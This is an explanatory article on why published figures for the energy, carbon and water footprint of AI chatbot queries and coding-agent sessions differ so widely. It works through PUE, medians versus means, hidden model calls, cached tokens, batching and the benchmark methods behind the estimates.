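# Why estimates of AI's energy, carbon and water footprint differ, and how disputed accounting enters policy

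## The published figures and the terms needed to read them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on computers in buildings called data centres, which use electricity. Power stations that burn coal or gas to supply it emit carbon dioxide, and water evaporates both at power stations and in the equipment that cools the data centres. Making the computers also takes energy and water. AI's environmental footprint consists of all this energy and water use and the carbon dioxide emitted. People usually quote it for a single question put to a chatbot, since that is the part a user can see. Academics, research groups and AI companies have published such figures since 2023, and their estimates differ tenfold, in some cases more than a hundredfold.

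The table below lists eight of the most quoted figures, two of which date from 2023. In *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, Alex de Vries (2023), a doctoral student in Amsterdam and founder of the research company Digiconomist, estimated the electricity used to produce a ChatGPT reply. In *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated the water used to produce replies from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

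The other six figures are from 2025. In February the research group Epoch AI revisited de Vries's number. In June Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave figures for ChatGPT in a blog post; the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces the passage. In July the French company Mistral AI, which makes the chatbot Le Chat, published *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). In August Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. The same month an AI lab at the University of Rhode Island estimated the electricity use of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher* is one of several press accounts of the estimate. The last figure is from *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*,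 by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft.

In the table, Wh stands for watt-hours of electricity, mL for millilitres of water, and g CO2e for grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, which expresses other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

| Source | Date | Figure | Unit | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries | Oct 2023 | about 3 Wh | one ChatGPT request | servers at full power, without cooling |
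| Li and colleagues | 2023 | 500 mL | 10 to 50 medium-length GPT-3 replies | water at the data centre and at power stations, without hardware manufacture |
| Epoch AI | Feb 2025 | 0.3 Wh | one typical GPT-4o query | servers and data-centre overhead |
| Altman, in Willison | Jun 2025 | 0.34 Wh; about 0.3 mL | the average ChatGPT query | not stated |
| Mistral AI | Jul 2025 | 1.14 g CO2e; 45 mL | one 400-token reply | electricity and hardware manufacture; training reported separately |
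| Elsworth and colleagues | Aug 2025 | 0.24 Wh; 0.03 g CO2e; 0.26 mL | the median Gemini text prompt | servers, idle machines and overhead; hardware manufacture in the carbon figure; cooling water only |
| Rhode Island lab, in Tom's Hardware | Aug 2025 | about 18 Wh on average; up to 40 Wh | one GPT-5 query; one medium-length reply | servers and overhead, if the lab kept to its published method |
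| Oviedo and colleagues | 2025 | 0.31 Wh | the median query to a large model | servers and data-centre overhead |

The Rhode Island energy estimate averages about 75 times Google's figure, and its upper value is more than 160 times Google's. Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's, and its carbon figure is 30 to 40 times Google's.

All eight figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, but people still quote them. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (September 2026), a paper on AI's water use, repeats the estimate of half a litre for 10 to 50 replies. In November 2026, Mukherjee was still disputing Google's water figure in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

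### The terms

A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household bill. Elsworth and colleagues compare their figure of 0.24 Wh to just under nine seconds of television. By Epoch AI's figures, an average American household uses more than 28,000 Wh a day, so even the 40 Wh reply at the top of the range is about one seven-hundredth of that. These small amounts add up over the 2.5 billion requests that ChatGPT receives each day, according to Tom's Hardware.

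Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In **training**, developers feed the model huge amounts of text and adjust the parameters until it predicts the text well. **Inference** is running the trained model to answer requests. Training happens once or occasionally and uses a great deal of electricity each time (the usual estimate for GPT-3 is 1,287,000 kWh). Inference uses a little electricity for every request, for as long as the model stays in service.

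Models read and write text in **tokens**, which are often fragments of words. An OpenAI token averages three quarters of a word, and at that rate Mistral's 400-token reply is about 300 words long.

A data centre also uses electricity for cooling, lighting and power conversion. **Power usage effectiveness** (PUE) is the total electricity entering the building divided by the electricity reaching the computers. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour used for computing requires another 0.2 kilowatt-hours of overhead. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centres. The default is 1.45 in the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, a public tool for estimating the footprint of models whose makers disclose little. The equivalent measure for water, **water usage effectiveness** (WUE), is the litres used on site per kilowatt-hour reaching the computers.

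Two more terms come from life-cycle assessment, the practice of adding up a product's environmental effects. The **functional unit** is the amount of use that a footprint covers. In the table it is variously an average query, a median prompt, a reply of fixed length and a batch of 10 to 50 replies. The CLEER Dashboard uses the session, which may be a chat or a run of work by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. The **system boundary** is the set of activities whose energy, emissions or water an author counts. Mistral AI and Elsworth and colleagues both exclude the phone or laptop on which the user reads the answer. Mistral AI includes hardware manufacture, which Li and colleagues leave out for lack of public data.

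### The sum behind a footprint

Nearly every figure of this kind is some version of one sum, often with terms missing:

**footprint per query = (computer energy × PUE × emission or water factor) + a share of training + a share of hardware**

Computer energy is what the servers use to answer the query. Multiplying by PUE adds the building's overhead. The emission factor is the grams of CO2e released per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and the water factor is the litres consumed per kilowatt-hour. An energy figure is calculated without either factor. The last two terms are shares of one-off footprints. The footprint of training is divided among all the queries the model will ever answer, and the footprint of making the servers among all the work they do before they are scrapped.

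Some made-up round numbers illustrate the calculation. If the servers use 0.5 Wh on a query, in a building with a PUE of 1.2, on a grid that emits 400 g CO2e per kWh, the query takes 0.6 Wh of electricity and emits 0.24 g CO2e. If training emitted 10,000 tonnes and the model answers 100 billion queries in its lifetime, training adds 0.1 g per query. If making a server emitted 5 tonnes and it handles 100 million queries, manufacturing adds another 0.05 g. The total is 0.39 g per query.

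Water needs one adjustment, because operators state on-site WUE per kilowatt-hour *reaching the computers*. PUE therefore has no place in the on-site part. It does belong in the part for power stations, which have to supply the overhead as well. Li and colleagues write the operating part of the sum as

water = computer energy × (on-site WUE + PUE × power-station water factor)

If the same 0.5 Wh query runs in a data centre with an on-site WUE of 1 litre per kWh, and the power station uses 3 litres of water per kWh, the query uses 0.5 mL of water at the data centre and 1.8 mL at the power station.

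Most of the calculation is multiplication, so modest disagreements about the inputs compound. Two imaginary analysts, Anna and Ben, both want to estimate the carbon emissions from the electricity used for one query to the same chatbot.

| Choice | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reply | 200 tokens | 600 tokens |
| Electricity per 1,000 tokens, overhead included | 1 Wh | 3 Wh |
| Emission factor | 100 g per kWh | 300 g per kWh |
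| Electricity per query | 0.2 Wh | 1.8 Wh |
| Carbon per query | 0.02 g | 0.54 g |

Ben's answer is 27 times Anna's (3 × 3 × 3), and neither has made a mistake. Anna may be assuming quick questions, busy servers that handle many requests at once, and the electricity mix in the company's clean-power contracts. Ben may be assuming requests for essays, less busy servers, and the electricity mix of the local grid. A fourth threefold difference in their assumptions would put their answers 81 times apart.

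Errors in the added terms affect the total less. Tripling the hardware share in the earlier example, from 0.05 g to 0.15 g, raises the total only from 0.39 g to 0.49 g.

Disagreements can also cancel out, so two matching totals are weaker evidence than they seem. If Ben had differed from Anna only in assuming replies three times as long and an emission factor a third the size, both would have reported 0.02 g.

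### Meters, tests and assumptions

Only one figure in the table comes from a company's own meters and has a published method. Elsworth and colleagues measured the power drawn by the machines that serve Gemini and divided the energy by the number of prompts. Nobody outside Google can repeat the measurement, but it is still a better guide to Gemini's energy use in May 2025 than an estimate based on an outsider's guess at Google's hardware would be.

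Altman's number may also come from meters, but he gave no method, and Oviedo and colleagues list it as "unclear if measured or estimated". Mistral's comes from a life-cycle assessment the company carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. Two other consultancies reviewed the assessment. Mistral calls the result a first approximation. It had to approximate the footprint of making the chips, which is a significant part of the total.

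Oviedo and colleagues calculated the Microsoft figure by combining published speed tests of open models with assumed ranges for power draw, PUE and reply length. Open models are those whose parameters anyone may download and run on known hardware. The middle half of the simulated queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

The remaining four lean mainly on assumptions:

- De Vries took 0.3 Wh for a Google search, a number Google published in 2009, and multiplied it by ten because Alphabet's chairman had said that a chatbot exchange might cost ten times as much. He then checked the result against an analyst firm's estimate of how many servers ChatGPT needed, which gave at most 2.9 Wh.
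- Epoch AI calculated from an assumed size for GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not disclosed, and an assumed chip and length of reply.
- Li and colleagues assumed 0.004 kWh of server energy per request and applied Microsoft's published efficiency figures.
- The Rhode Island lab's method, which Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) set out in *How Hungry is AI?*, is to time a model's answers from outside and multiply by the power of the hardware it probably runs on.

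Tom's Hardware warns that the hardware and usage assumptions behind the GPT-5 estimate may be inaccurate. The warning is fair, but an estimate based on assumptions can still be close to the true figure. Jegham and colleagues used the same method to estimate that a short GPT-4o query uses 0.42 Wh, about a quarter more than Altman's average for ChatGPT.

Four of the energy figures fall between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh per query. Their agreement is probably some evidence for that range, since they were produced in very different ways. But all except Epoch AI's come from companies that sell AI, and the inputs agree less closely than the totals. Epoch AI assumed a reply of 500 tokens, while Oviedo and colleagues used a median of 300, so their nearly identical figures per query imply rather different figures per token.

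### Two kinds of accounting

**Attributional accounting** divides existing emissions among the activities that the accountant holds responsible for them. If this is done consistently, the shares add up to the total. **Consequential accounting** estimates how a decision changes total emissions. This always requires assumptions about what would have happened without the decision, because that can't be observed.

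If a bus burns 20 litres of diesel on its route with 40 people on board, an attributional account assigns half a litre to each passenger. A consequential account counts the extra fuel burned because one more person boards. That is almost nothing, since the bus was going to run anyway, but it is closer to 20 litres if the extra passenger leads the company to add a second bus. Both accounts are correct. None of the eight figures in the table is an estimate of what would have happened if the user had not asked the question.

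## What counts as one query

A language model completes one **model call** each time it reads some text and writes a reply. An ordinary chat message leads to one call. A message to a reasoning model also leads to one call, but that call may run to thousands of tokens because the model writes out its working before the answer. An AI agent makes many calls for a single instruction because it goes back to the model after every command it runs and every file it opens. Anyone who counts only what users type will record one query in all three cases.

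Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated six kinds of request, three of which appear in the table below. The other rows come from Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Both are heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and worked from the logs on their own computers.

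| Unit | Electricity | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| General chat request (mean) | 0.26 Wh | Garland and Heneghan |
| Reasoning request (mean) | 1.6 Wh | Garland and Heneghan |
| Deep problem-solving request (mean) | 5.5 Wh | Garland and Heneghan |
| Coding-agent session (median) | 41 Wh | Couch |
| Prompt to a coding agent (mean) | about 150 Wh | Hausfather |
| Coding-agent session (median) | about 600 Wh | Hausfather |

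The first three rows use the same assumptions about chips, buildings and models, so the 20-fold spread between them comes from how much text the model reads and writes. Oviedo and colleagues found a similar effect for large models on busy servers, where replies 15 times longer took 13 times the energy.

### Google's median prompt

Google's 0.24 Wh is its figure for the "median Gemini Apps text prompt". That sounds as if Google had measured every prompt, lined them all up and picked the middle one. What Elsworth and colleagues describe is a ranking of models:

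1. For each model behind Gemini, they work out the average energy per prompt.
2. They rank the models from the lowest average to the highest.
3. They count prompts along the ranking until they reach half of the total.
4. They report the average of the model that served the halfway prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot runs on three models.

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
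|---|---|---|
| Small | 45% | 0.1 Wh |
| Medium | 40% | 0.3 Wh |
| Large | 15% | 3 Wh |

The small model handles the 45% of prompts that use the least energy, so the median prompt goes to the medium model and the company publishes 0.3 Wh. The mean over all prompts is about 0.6 Wh. If the large model's average rose tenfold, to 30 Wh, the mean would rise to about 4.7 Wh, but the published median would still be 0.3 Wh.

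The 0.24 Wh figure is therefore a mean over the prompts that one model served. Very long prompts to that model raise it, so it may well be higher than the energy the true median prompt used. Prompts to models further up the ranking don't affect it, however much energy they use. Google has not named the model. Couch complains that nobody can tell from the paper how many tokens a median prompt has, or whether it includes features such as web search.

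Elsworth and colleagues prefer a median because energy per prompt is skewed. A few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy because they are very long or go to models whose machines are mostly idle. These outliers also change a lot over time, so a mean would fluctuate with them and would not describe typical use. The median is therefore a good choice for estimating what a typical chat message uses. But only the mean can be multiplied by the number of prompts to give total energy use, and Google has not published it.

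The rule also matters for Google's best-known claim about progress, that energy for the median prompt fell 33-fold from May 2024 to May 2025. In the invented example, suppose the small model's share rises from 45% to 55% and the medium model's falls to 30%. The small model now handles the median prompt. The published figure drops threefold, from 0.3 Wh to 0.1 Wh, while the mean falls by about 3% and no model has become more efficient.

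Something like this probably accounts for part of the 33-fold fall. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to "model improvements" and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. They list distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, among the likely causes of the improvements, and name the small Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models as products of it. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, thinks it safe to assume that Google phased out older models during the year, given how many new ones it announced. The model in the middle place therefore probably changed between the two months. Outsiders cannot work out how much of the factor of 23 comes from that change, because Google has published neither the models nor their shares of the traffic.

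A switch to a smaller model can be a real saving. If it answers as well as the old one, the user has lost nothing, and Google reports that the quality of responses went up. The trouble comes when people read the 33-fold fall as applying to all of Gemini's prompts, which the method cannot show. (People also misquote the number. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), an accounting framework by Bistline and colleagues at the carbon-accounting company Watershed, has energy falling 47-fold in one caption. That is Google's figure for emissions from electricity.)

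### How far the mean is from the median

Since Google has not published a mean, Garland and Heneghan, who work at Griffith University in Australia, built a simulation to estimate one. For each simulated request they calculate

energy = server power × (input tokens × time per input token + output tokens × time per output token)

and then add the building's overhead and an allowance of 31% for networking, spare machines and quiet hours. They draw the number of tokens at random from distributions in which most requests are short and a few are very long. As nobody outside the big companies knows how their models are built, the simulation uses four stand-ins based on large open models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. To check the method, they compared its predicted speeds with 13 published tests that they had not used for tuning. Twelve of the predictions were within a factor of two.

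The median request in the simulation uses 0.297 Wh, and the mean is 0.797 Wh. The most demanding 10% of requests use 57.8% of the electricity, and the top 1% use 22.6%.

Garland and Heneghan apply this to a November 2026 *Washington Post* article in which Dunn and Zhao equated a median query with running a microwave oven for one second, and 100 questions with heating a burrito. Multiplying the median by 100 gives 29.7 Wh, enough to run a 1,000-watt microwave for a little under two minutes. But 100 calls drawn from the simulated mix use 79.7 Wh on average, enough for nearly five minutes, because a few of them use much more energy than the median.

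The error is larger for an institution, because users' messages also trigger calls that users didn't type. The figures cover one year at a simulated university with 20,000 students. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

| | 2026, observed use | 2030, high integration |
|---|---|---|
| Messages typed by users | 17.2 million | 64.6 million |
| Model calls | 19.4 million | 140.2 million |
| Messages × median energy | 5.1 MWh | 19.2 MWh |
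| Full simulated total | 17.3 MWh | 287.4 MWh |
| Underestimate | 3.4 times | 15 times |

The gap between mean and median contributes a factor of 2.7 in both columns. In 2026 the hidden calls add little: there are 1.13 calls per message, and the average call uses 1.12 times the reference mean. In the 2030 scenario there are 2.2 calls per message, and the average call uses 2.6 times the reference mean, since agents feed long documents and earlier results back into the model. Agents' share of the university's AI electricity goes from about 8% to about 78%. (An introductory box in the paper gives the underestimate as "between a factor of two and six", which does not fit the paper's own totals.)

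The mean energy per query is clearly higher than the median, because Elsworth and colleagues report skewed data from Google's own machines, and a few very energy-intensive prompts will pull the mean up. The size of the gap is much less certain, because Garland and Heneghan chose the mix of tasks themselves, guided by scattered evidence. Moving 5% of requests from general chat to deep problem solving would raise the mean by 0.26 Wh, about a third. They call the 2030 scenario a stress test, and its rate of agent use is an assumption. The scenario also holds the efficiency of chips and models at today's level. This affects the 287 MWh figure more than the factor of 15, because the ratio would stay the same if every kind of call became more efficient by the same proportion.

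The simulated median is close to the figures from Google, Microsoft and Altman, which the authors find reassuring. The match with Microsoft's figure is weaker support than it looks, because the simulation takes its assumptions about server power, overhead and spare capacity from Oviedo and colleagues.

### What an agent's task uses

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so an agent's software resends the whole history of the task with every call, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of each command. In a task with 50 steps, it may send the initial instructions 50 times.

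In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models work as agents to fix 500 real software faults, four times each. On average, a fix took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and input tokens made up most of the cost. Energy use need not rise by the same factor, because providers keep the intermediate results for text the model has already processed in a **cache**, and reading a token from the cache takes less work than processing it again. Any estimate of agents' energy use depends on how much less work a cached token takes, and no AI company has published that figure for its own service.

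Couch, who writes software, made his estimate in January 2026. He began with Epoch AI's estimate that a GPT-4o query with 100,000 input tokens uses 40 Wh. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token, so he assumed that an output token also takes five times the energy. From these figures he calculated 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. He also used prices to estimate 39 Wh per million tokens read from the cache, which cost a tenth as much as fresh input, and 490 Wh per million tokens written to it.

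Couch's median session had 24 model calls and about 592,000 tokens. He estimates that it used 41 Wh and that his median day used 1,300 Wh. He calls these estimates "napkin math" and admits that prices reflect business strategy as well as energy. He chose the most pessimistic of Epoch AI's three cases. The middle one, with 10,000 input tokens, would have roughly halved his rates.

Hausfather published his own count in August 2026. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which made more than 14,000 model calls and processed 3.2 billion tokens. Cache reads made up 96% of the tokens, and text the model wrote made up about 0.4%. He converted tokens to energy using three sets of published rates, including Couch's, and estimated the total at about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh.

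Dividing 170 kWh by 1,138 prompts gives about 150 watt-hours per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's 0.24 Wh. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* reports that his median prompt used 150 *kilowatt*-hours, but at that rate his eight weeks would have taken about 170,000 kWh, as much as an average American household uses in about sixteen years. The 150 Wh is also a mean, not a median, while Google's figure is a median. Compared with Garland and Heneghan's mean for all requests, the mean agent prompt used about 190 times as much energy.

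Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, nearly 15 times as much as Couch's. Almost all of that difference comes from the amount of work done. Hausfather's sessions typically used about ten million tokens and included large data analyses split among several agents. Energy use per million tokens was similar, at 69 Wh for Couch's median session and 53 Wh for Hausfather's eight weeks as a whole.

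They agree partly because both assume that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a fresh one. Some evidence suggests that a tenth is too low. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula for the energy of a model call and fitted it to measurements of 13 open models. They applied it to a typical call from GitHub's coding agent, in which 63,000 of the 68,000 input tokens were cached. On the small model they used, those 63,000 tokens add 0.46 Wh if the model processes them afresh and 0.15 Wh, about a third as much, if it reads them from the cache. A ratio of a third would put Hausfather's total above the top of his range, since he tried nothing higher than a quarter. But the ratio is probably lower for the much larger models behind Claude Code, because in the formula the energy for fresh tokens rises faster with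 model size than the energy for cached tokens.

### Tokens, tasks or users

If one prompt can use anywhere from a quarter of a watt-hour to a few hundred, the prompt is a poor unit for anything but simple chat. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes measuring emissions per million tokens instead. Many companies already track tokens to control costs, and a token count includes hidden calls. By the framework's estimate, one request to an agent can trigger from 5 to more than 50 hidden calls.

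An objection to per-token figures is that tokens differ in energy use too. By Couch's rates, an output token takes 50 times as much energy as a cached one, so a single rate for all tokens would give a badly wrong estimate for an agent whose tokens are 96% cache reads. Energy per token can also rise with the length of the answer. In one small reasoning model that Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues examined, an answer 5.8 times longer took 25 times the energy. Oviedo and colleagues found a nearly proportional rise, but the two studies assume very different models and serving conditions. A usable per-token figure therefore needs separate rates for fresh input, cached input and output, for each model, and preferably for long and short contexts.

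Energy per token cannot show which model is the better choice for a job. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same faults. A model that uses half the energy per token but three times the tokens uses 50% more energy overall. Energy per completed task is the right figure for comparing models, as long as the author also reports how well each model did the task. Otherwise, as Garland and Heneghan point out, a weak model that gives short answers will look efficient.

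Energy per task is much less useful for accounting, because tasks vary so much. When the same model tried to fix the same fault four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. A company also can't predict how much energy a task will use from how hard it looks. Of the faults that experts expected to fix in under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average fault they expected to take over an hour. Failed attempts also use energy, and agents generally used more tokens on faults that no model fixed than on faults that every model fixed.

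Many organisations buy AI subscriptions and know how many people have accounts and what they paid, but have no token counts or task records. Llopis (2026), in *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories*, proposes four levels of method, depending on the data a buyer can get. He warns that the usual fallback, multiplying spending by an average for the whole computing and telecoms sector, overstates emissions 10 to 40 times. The gap is smaller in the Watershed framework's example, where $100,000 of spending gives 13.4 tonnes by the spending method and 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes from token counts.

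Counting users avoids the price problem, but it depends on users having similar usage. Garland and Heneghan simulate a university whose 20,000 students and their teachers use 17.3 MWh a year for AI at 2026 levels. Hausfather estimates that his own use of Claude Code takes about 1.1 MWh a year, so about sixteen people like him would use as much as that university. A per-user average is reliable only if an organisation counts its heavy agent users separately.

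## How the electricity for answering a query is measured or modelled

Estimates of the electricity used for the same unit, such as a chat reply of a few hundred tokens, can differ tenfold. Some authors calculate the figure from chip specifications, while others run an open model on hardware they can meter. Google metered its own live service. Much of the disagreement comes from how many requests the authors assume a chip handles at once and how much of the data centre they count.

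### Calculating from chip specifications

Modellers estimate the electricity for a reply by multiplying the time a chip spends on it by the power the chip draws. That time depends on how much arithmetic the reply needs, which is usually estimated as two operations per token for each **active parameter**, meaning each parameter the model uses on that token. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters on every token, but most large models since then use only a fraction of theirs.

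Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, estimated that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, and gave each of its 13 million users 15 replies a day. De Vries assumed that every server drew its full 6.5 kW around the clock, for a total of 564,000 kWh a day. Spread over 195 million daily replies, this comes to 2.9 Wh per reply, which he used to support his figure of 3 Wh.

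Epoch AI instead started its estimate from the model. It assumed that GPT-4o had 400 billion parameters, a quarter of them active, and ran on Nvidia's H100 chips, the successor to the A100. An H100 can in theory do 989 trillion operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed that it did a tenth of that. Each chip could draw up to 1,500 watts, including its share of the power used by the server and the building, and Epoch AI assumed that it drew 70% of this.

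| | De Vries | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of reply | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Operations per reply | 700 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Chip | A100 | H100 |
| Operations per second, per chip | about 55 trillion | about 99 trillion |
| Chip time per reply | 12.8 seconds | 1 second |
| Power per chip | about 810 W | 1,050 W |
| Energy per reply | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh |

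(The two rows on operations in de Vries's column follow from Patel and Ahmad's inputs and the two-operations rule.)

The shorter reply lowers the result by a factor of 4, and the smaller number of active parameters lowers it by 1.75. Everything else, including the newer chip, lowers it by only 1.4. The H100 setup performs nearly twice as many operations a second, but Epoch AI also assigned more power to each chip, partly because it included cooling, which de Vries left out. The three factors multiply to 9.8, which accounts for the whole gap.

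Reply length therefore matters most, and 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, which is very long for an answer to a chat question. Even 500 tokens was a cautious choice, since replies averaged under 300 in a dataset of chatbot conversations cited by Epoch AI. But requests have grown. Epoch AI's later article *Is a compute crunch coming?* uses 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens for a general request. The 2025 method would give 0.6 Wh for the output alone, and Epoch AI put a query with 10,000 input tokens at about 2.5 Wh. So 3 Wh was probably much too high for a typical chat question in 2025, but the same method gives a figure close to 3 Wh for a request of the size Epoch AI now treats as ordinary.

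Epoch AI checked its rough assumption that chips run at 10% of their top speed against the prices companies charged for using the open model Llama 3.1 405B, which averaged $3.50 per million output tokens. If the companies paid $2 an hour for each H100 and ran it at top speed, a million tokens would cost them 22 cents. If they made no profit, their chips ran at about 6% of top speed, which would raise the 0.3 Wh estimate to nearly 0.5 Wh. Any profit would mean the chips ran faster than that, so 10% is reasonable. With other plausible assumptions about model size, speed and length, Epoch AI's estimate could be as low as 0.1 Wh or as high as 4 Wh.

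De Vries wrote "at most" 2.9 Wh per query because servers rarely draw full power. Patel and Ahmad had assumed that the hardware was idle half the time. Oviedo and colleagues put the idle power of a more recent server at about a quarter of its peak. If ChatGPT's servers drew a quarter of their full power for half the day and 70% for the rest, the estimate would fall to about 1.4 Wh.

Estimates of electricity use are commonly based on rated power. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared such estimates with measurements on real chips and found that they were nearly always too high, by a factor of 4.1 in the worst case. Mosharaf Chowdhury, a co-author, told the University of Michigan (2026) that people worried about AI's energy use can be overly pessimistic and people who want more data centres are often overly optimistic, because nobody makes direct measurements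 available.

Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) avoid using rated power in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* by adding up the energy an H100 needs for each operation and for each bit it moves to or from memory. They count six operations per parameter per token, where Epoch AI counts two. Six is the usual figure for training, which also involves working back through the model to adjust it, so their figure for arithmetic is probably about three times too high. This should have little effect on their totals, because moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic, and they fitted the memory part of the formula to measured totals, which would absorb much of the error.

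### Why one request at a time wastes energy

A chip falls so far short of its top speed because it spends most of its time waiting for data. To write one token, it has to read all the active parameters from memory, and for the next token it has to read them again. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, all active, stored at 16 bits each. By the coefficients that Vartziotis and colleagues use, reading them once takes about 13 joules, and the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.1 joules. (A joule is one watt for one second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules.)

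Operators get round this by **batching**, or processing many requests at once. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to write the next token of every reply in the batch. With the same coefficients, a 300-token reply uses about 1.1 Wh if the chip processes it alone and 0.03 Wh if it shares the chip with 49 others.

The real saving is smaller because the chip also has to read each request's cache of earlier text, which other requests in the batch can't use. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, metered the chips while running 86 open models at the University of Oxford. They report that handling one request at a time can take substantially more energy per token than keeping the server full, and cite earlier work in which batch size changed energy per token several-fold.

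Energy use also depends on how requests are grouped into batches. In the simplest form of batching, all the requests start together, and the software pads short inputs with blanks to match the longest. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports that, in tests of this method on a small Llama model, energy per output token fell rapidly as batches grew, but padding raised the energy per real input token by nearly 25% at a batch size of 16. Commercial services use **continuous batching**, in which a new request replaces each one that finishes.

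Memory limits the size of a batch, because every request needs room for its cache. Chung and colleagues found that with large batches, Microsoft's Phi-3 Small, with 7 billion parameters, can use less energy per reply than Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion, because Mini needs three times as much memory for its cache and so fits fewer requests on the chip. Long replies also reduce batch size, both because they fill the memory and because short requests finish first, leaving the long ones in a small batch towards the end of a job. Yang and Armour found that late tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as early ones.

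A service also needs enough users to fill its batches. Waiting for more requests would save energy but delay the responses to earlier ones.

### Tests on open models

The earliest widely quoted measurement comes from BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that researchers put online in 2022. Over 18 days it answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, which de Vries calculates as 3.96 Wh per request. The measurement covered the AI chips, ordinary processors and memory, but not cooling.

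BLOOM's 4 Wh per query is more than ten times Epoch AI's figure for a model of roughly similar size, mainly because BLOOM received so few requests. Epoch AI notes that it received 558 an hour, or one every six or seven seconds, and handled them without batching. Its chips drew only about a quarter of their rated power on average, but the hardware as a whole still averaged about 2.1 kilowatts, and dividing that energy among so few requests gives a high figure for each. The 4 Wh is a sound measurement of a lightly used research server, but a commercial chatbot with millions of users works under very different conditions.

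Two public benchmarks have since tested many models on the same hardware. AI Energy Score, a project of Hugging Face and Salesforce, gives models star ratings based on how much energy the chips running them use on a given task, so that buyers can pick an efficient one. Its testers run one request at a time to keep comparisons simple.

ML.ENERGY, from the University of Michigan, aims to reproduce a busy commercial service. Chung and colleagues send a server more requests than it can take, wait until the batch is full, and measure only while it stays full. Since dozens of replies overlap, they cannot meter a single one, so they calculate

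**energy per reply = (energy while full ÷ tokens written while full) × average tokens per reply**

Both benchmarks count only the chips. They still disagree widely about the same model:

| Test | Model | Requests at once | Energy per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM online, 2022 | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | one | 4 Wh |
| AI Energy Score | Llama 3.1 70B | one | 1.72 Wh |
| ML.ENERGY, early 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B | full batch | about 0.28 Wh |
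| ML.ENERGY, version 3.0 | Llama 3.1 70B | full batch | 0.04 Wh |
| ML.ENERGY, version 3.0 | Llama 3.1 405B | full batch | 0.21 Wh |

Elsworth and colleagues cite the six-fold gap between 1.72 and 0.28 Wh as a sign of how much the method matters. Batching may explain much of the gap, since batch size can change energy per token several-fold, but the prompts also differed. The newer ML.ENERGY result in the table, which Oviedo and colleagues quote, is seven times lower than the 0.28 Wh figure, probably because of better serving software and larger batches. Oviedo and colleagues also list a separate measurement of 0.08 Wh for this model, so the low figures come from more than one laboratory.

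ML.ENERGY is clearly the better guide to how much electricity a popular service uses. However, its figures are a best case, because real services have quiet hours and ML.ENERGY leaves out the periods when the server is filling up or emptying. AI Energy Score is more defensible as a way of ranking models, but the Phi-3 example shows that a ranking measured with one request at a time may not hold on a full server.

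People keep citing old benchmark results after the software has changed. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused to give reporters at *MIT Technology Review* useful figures, according to Willison. The reporters instead used ML.ENERGY's tests of Llama models and doubled the chip energy to account for everything else in the data centre. This gave 6,706 joules, or 1.9 Wh, per reply for Llama 3.1 405B. Doubling the newer figure of 0.21 Wh gives 0.42 Wh.

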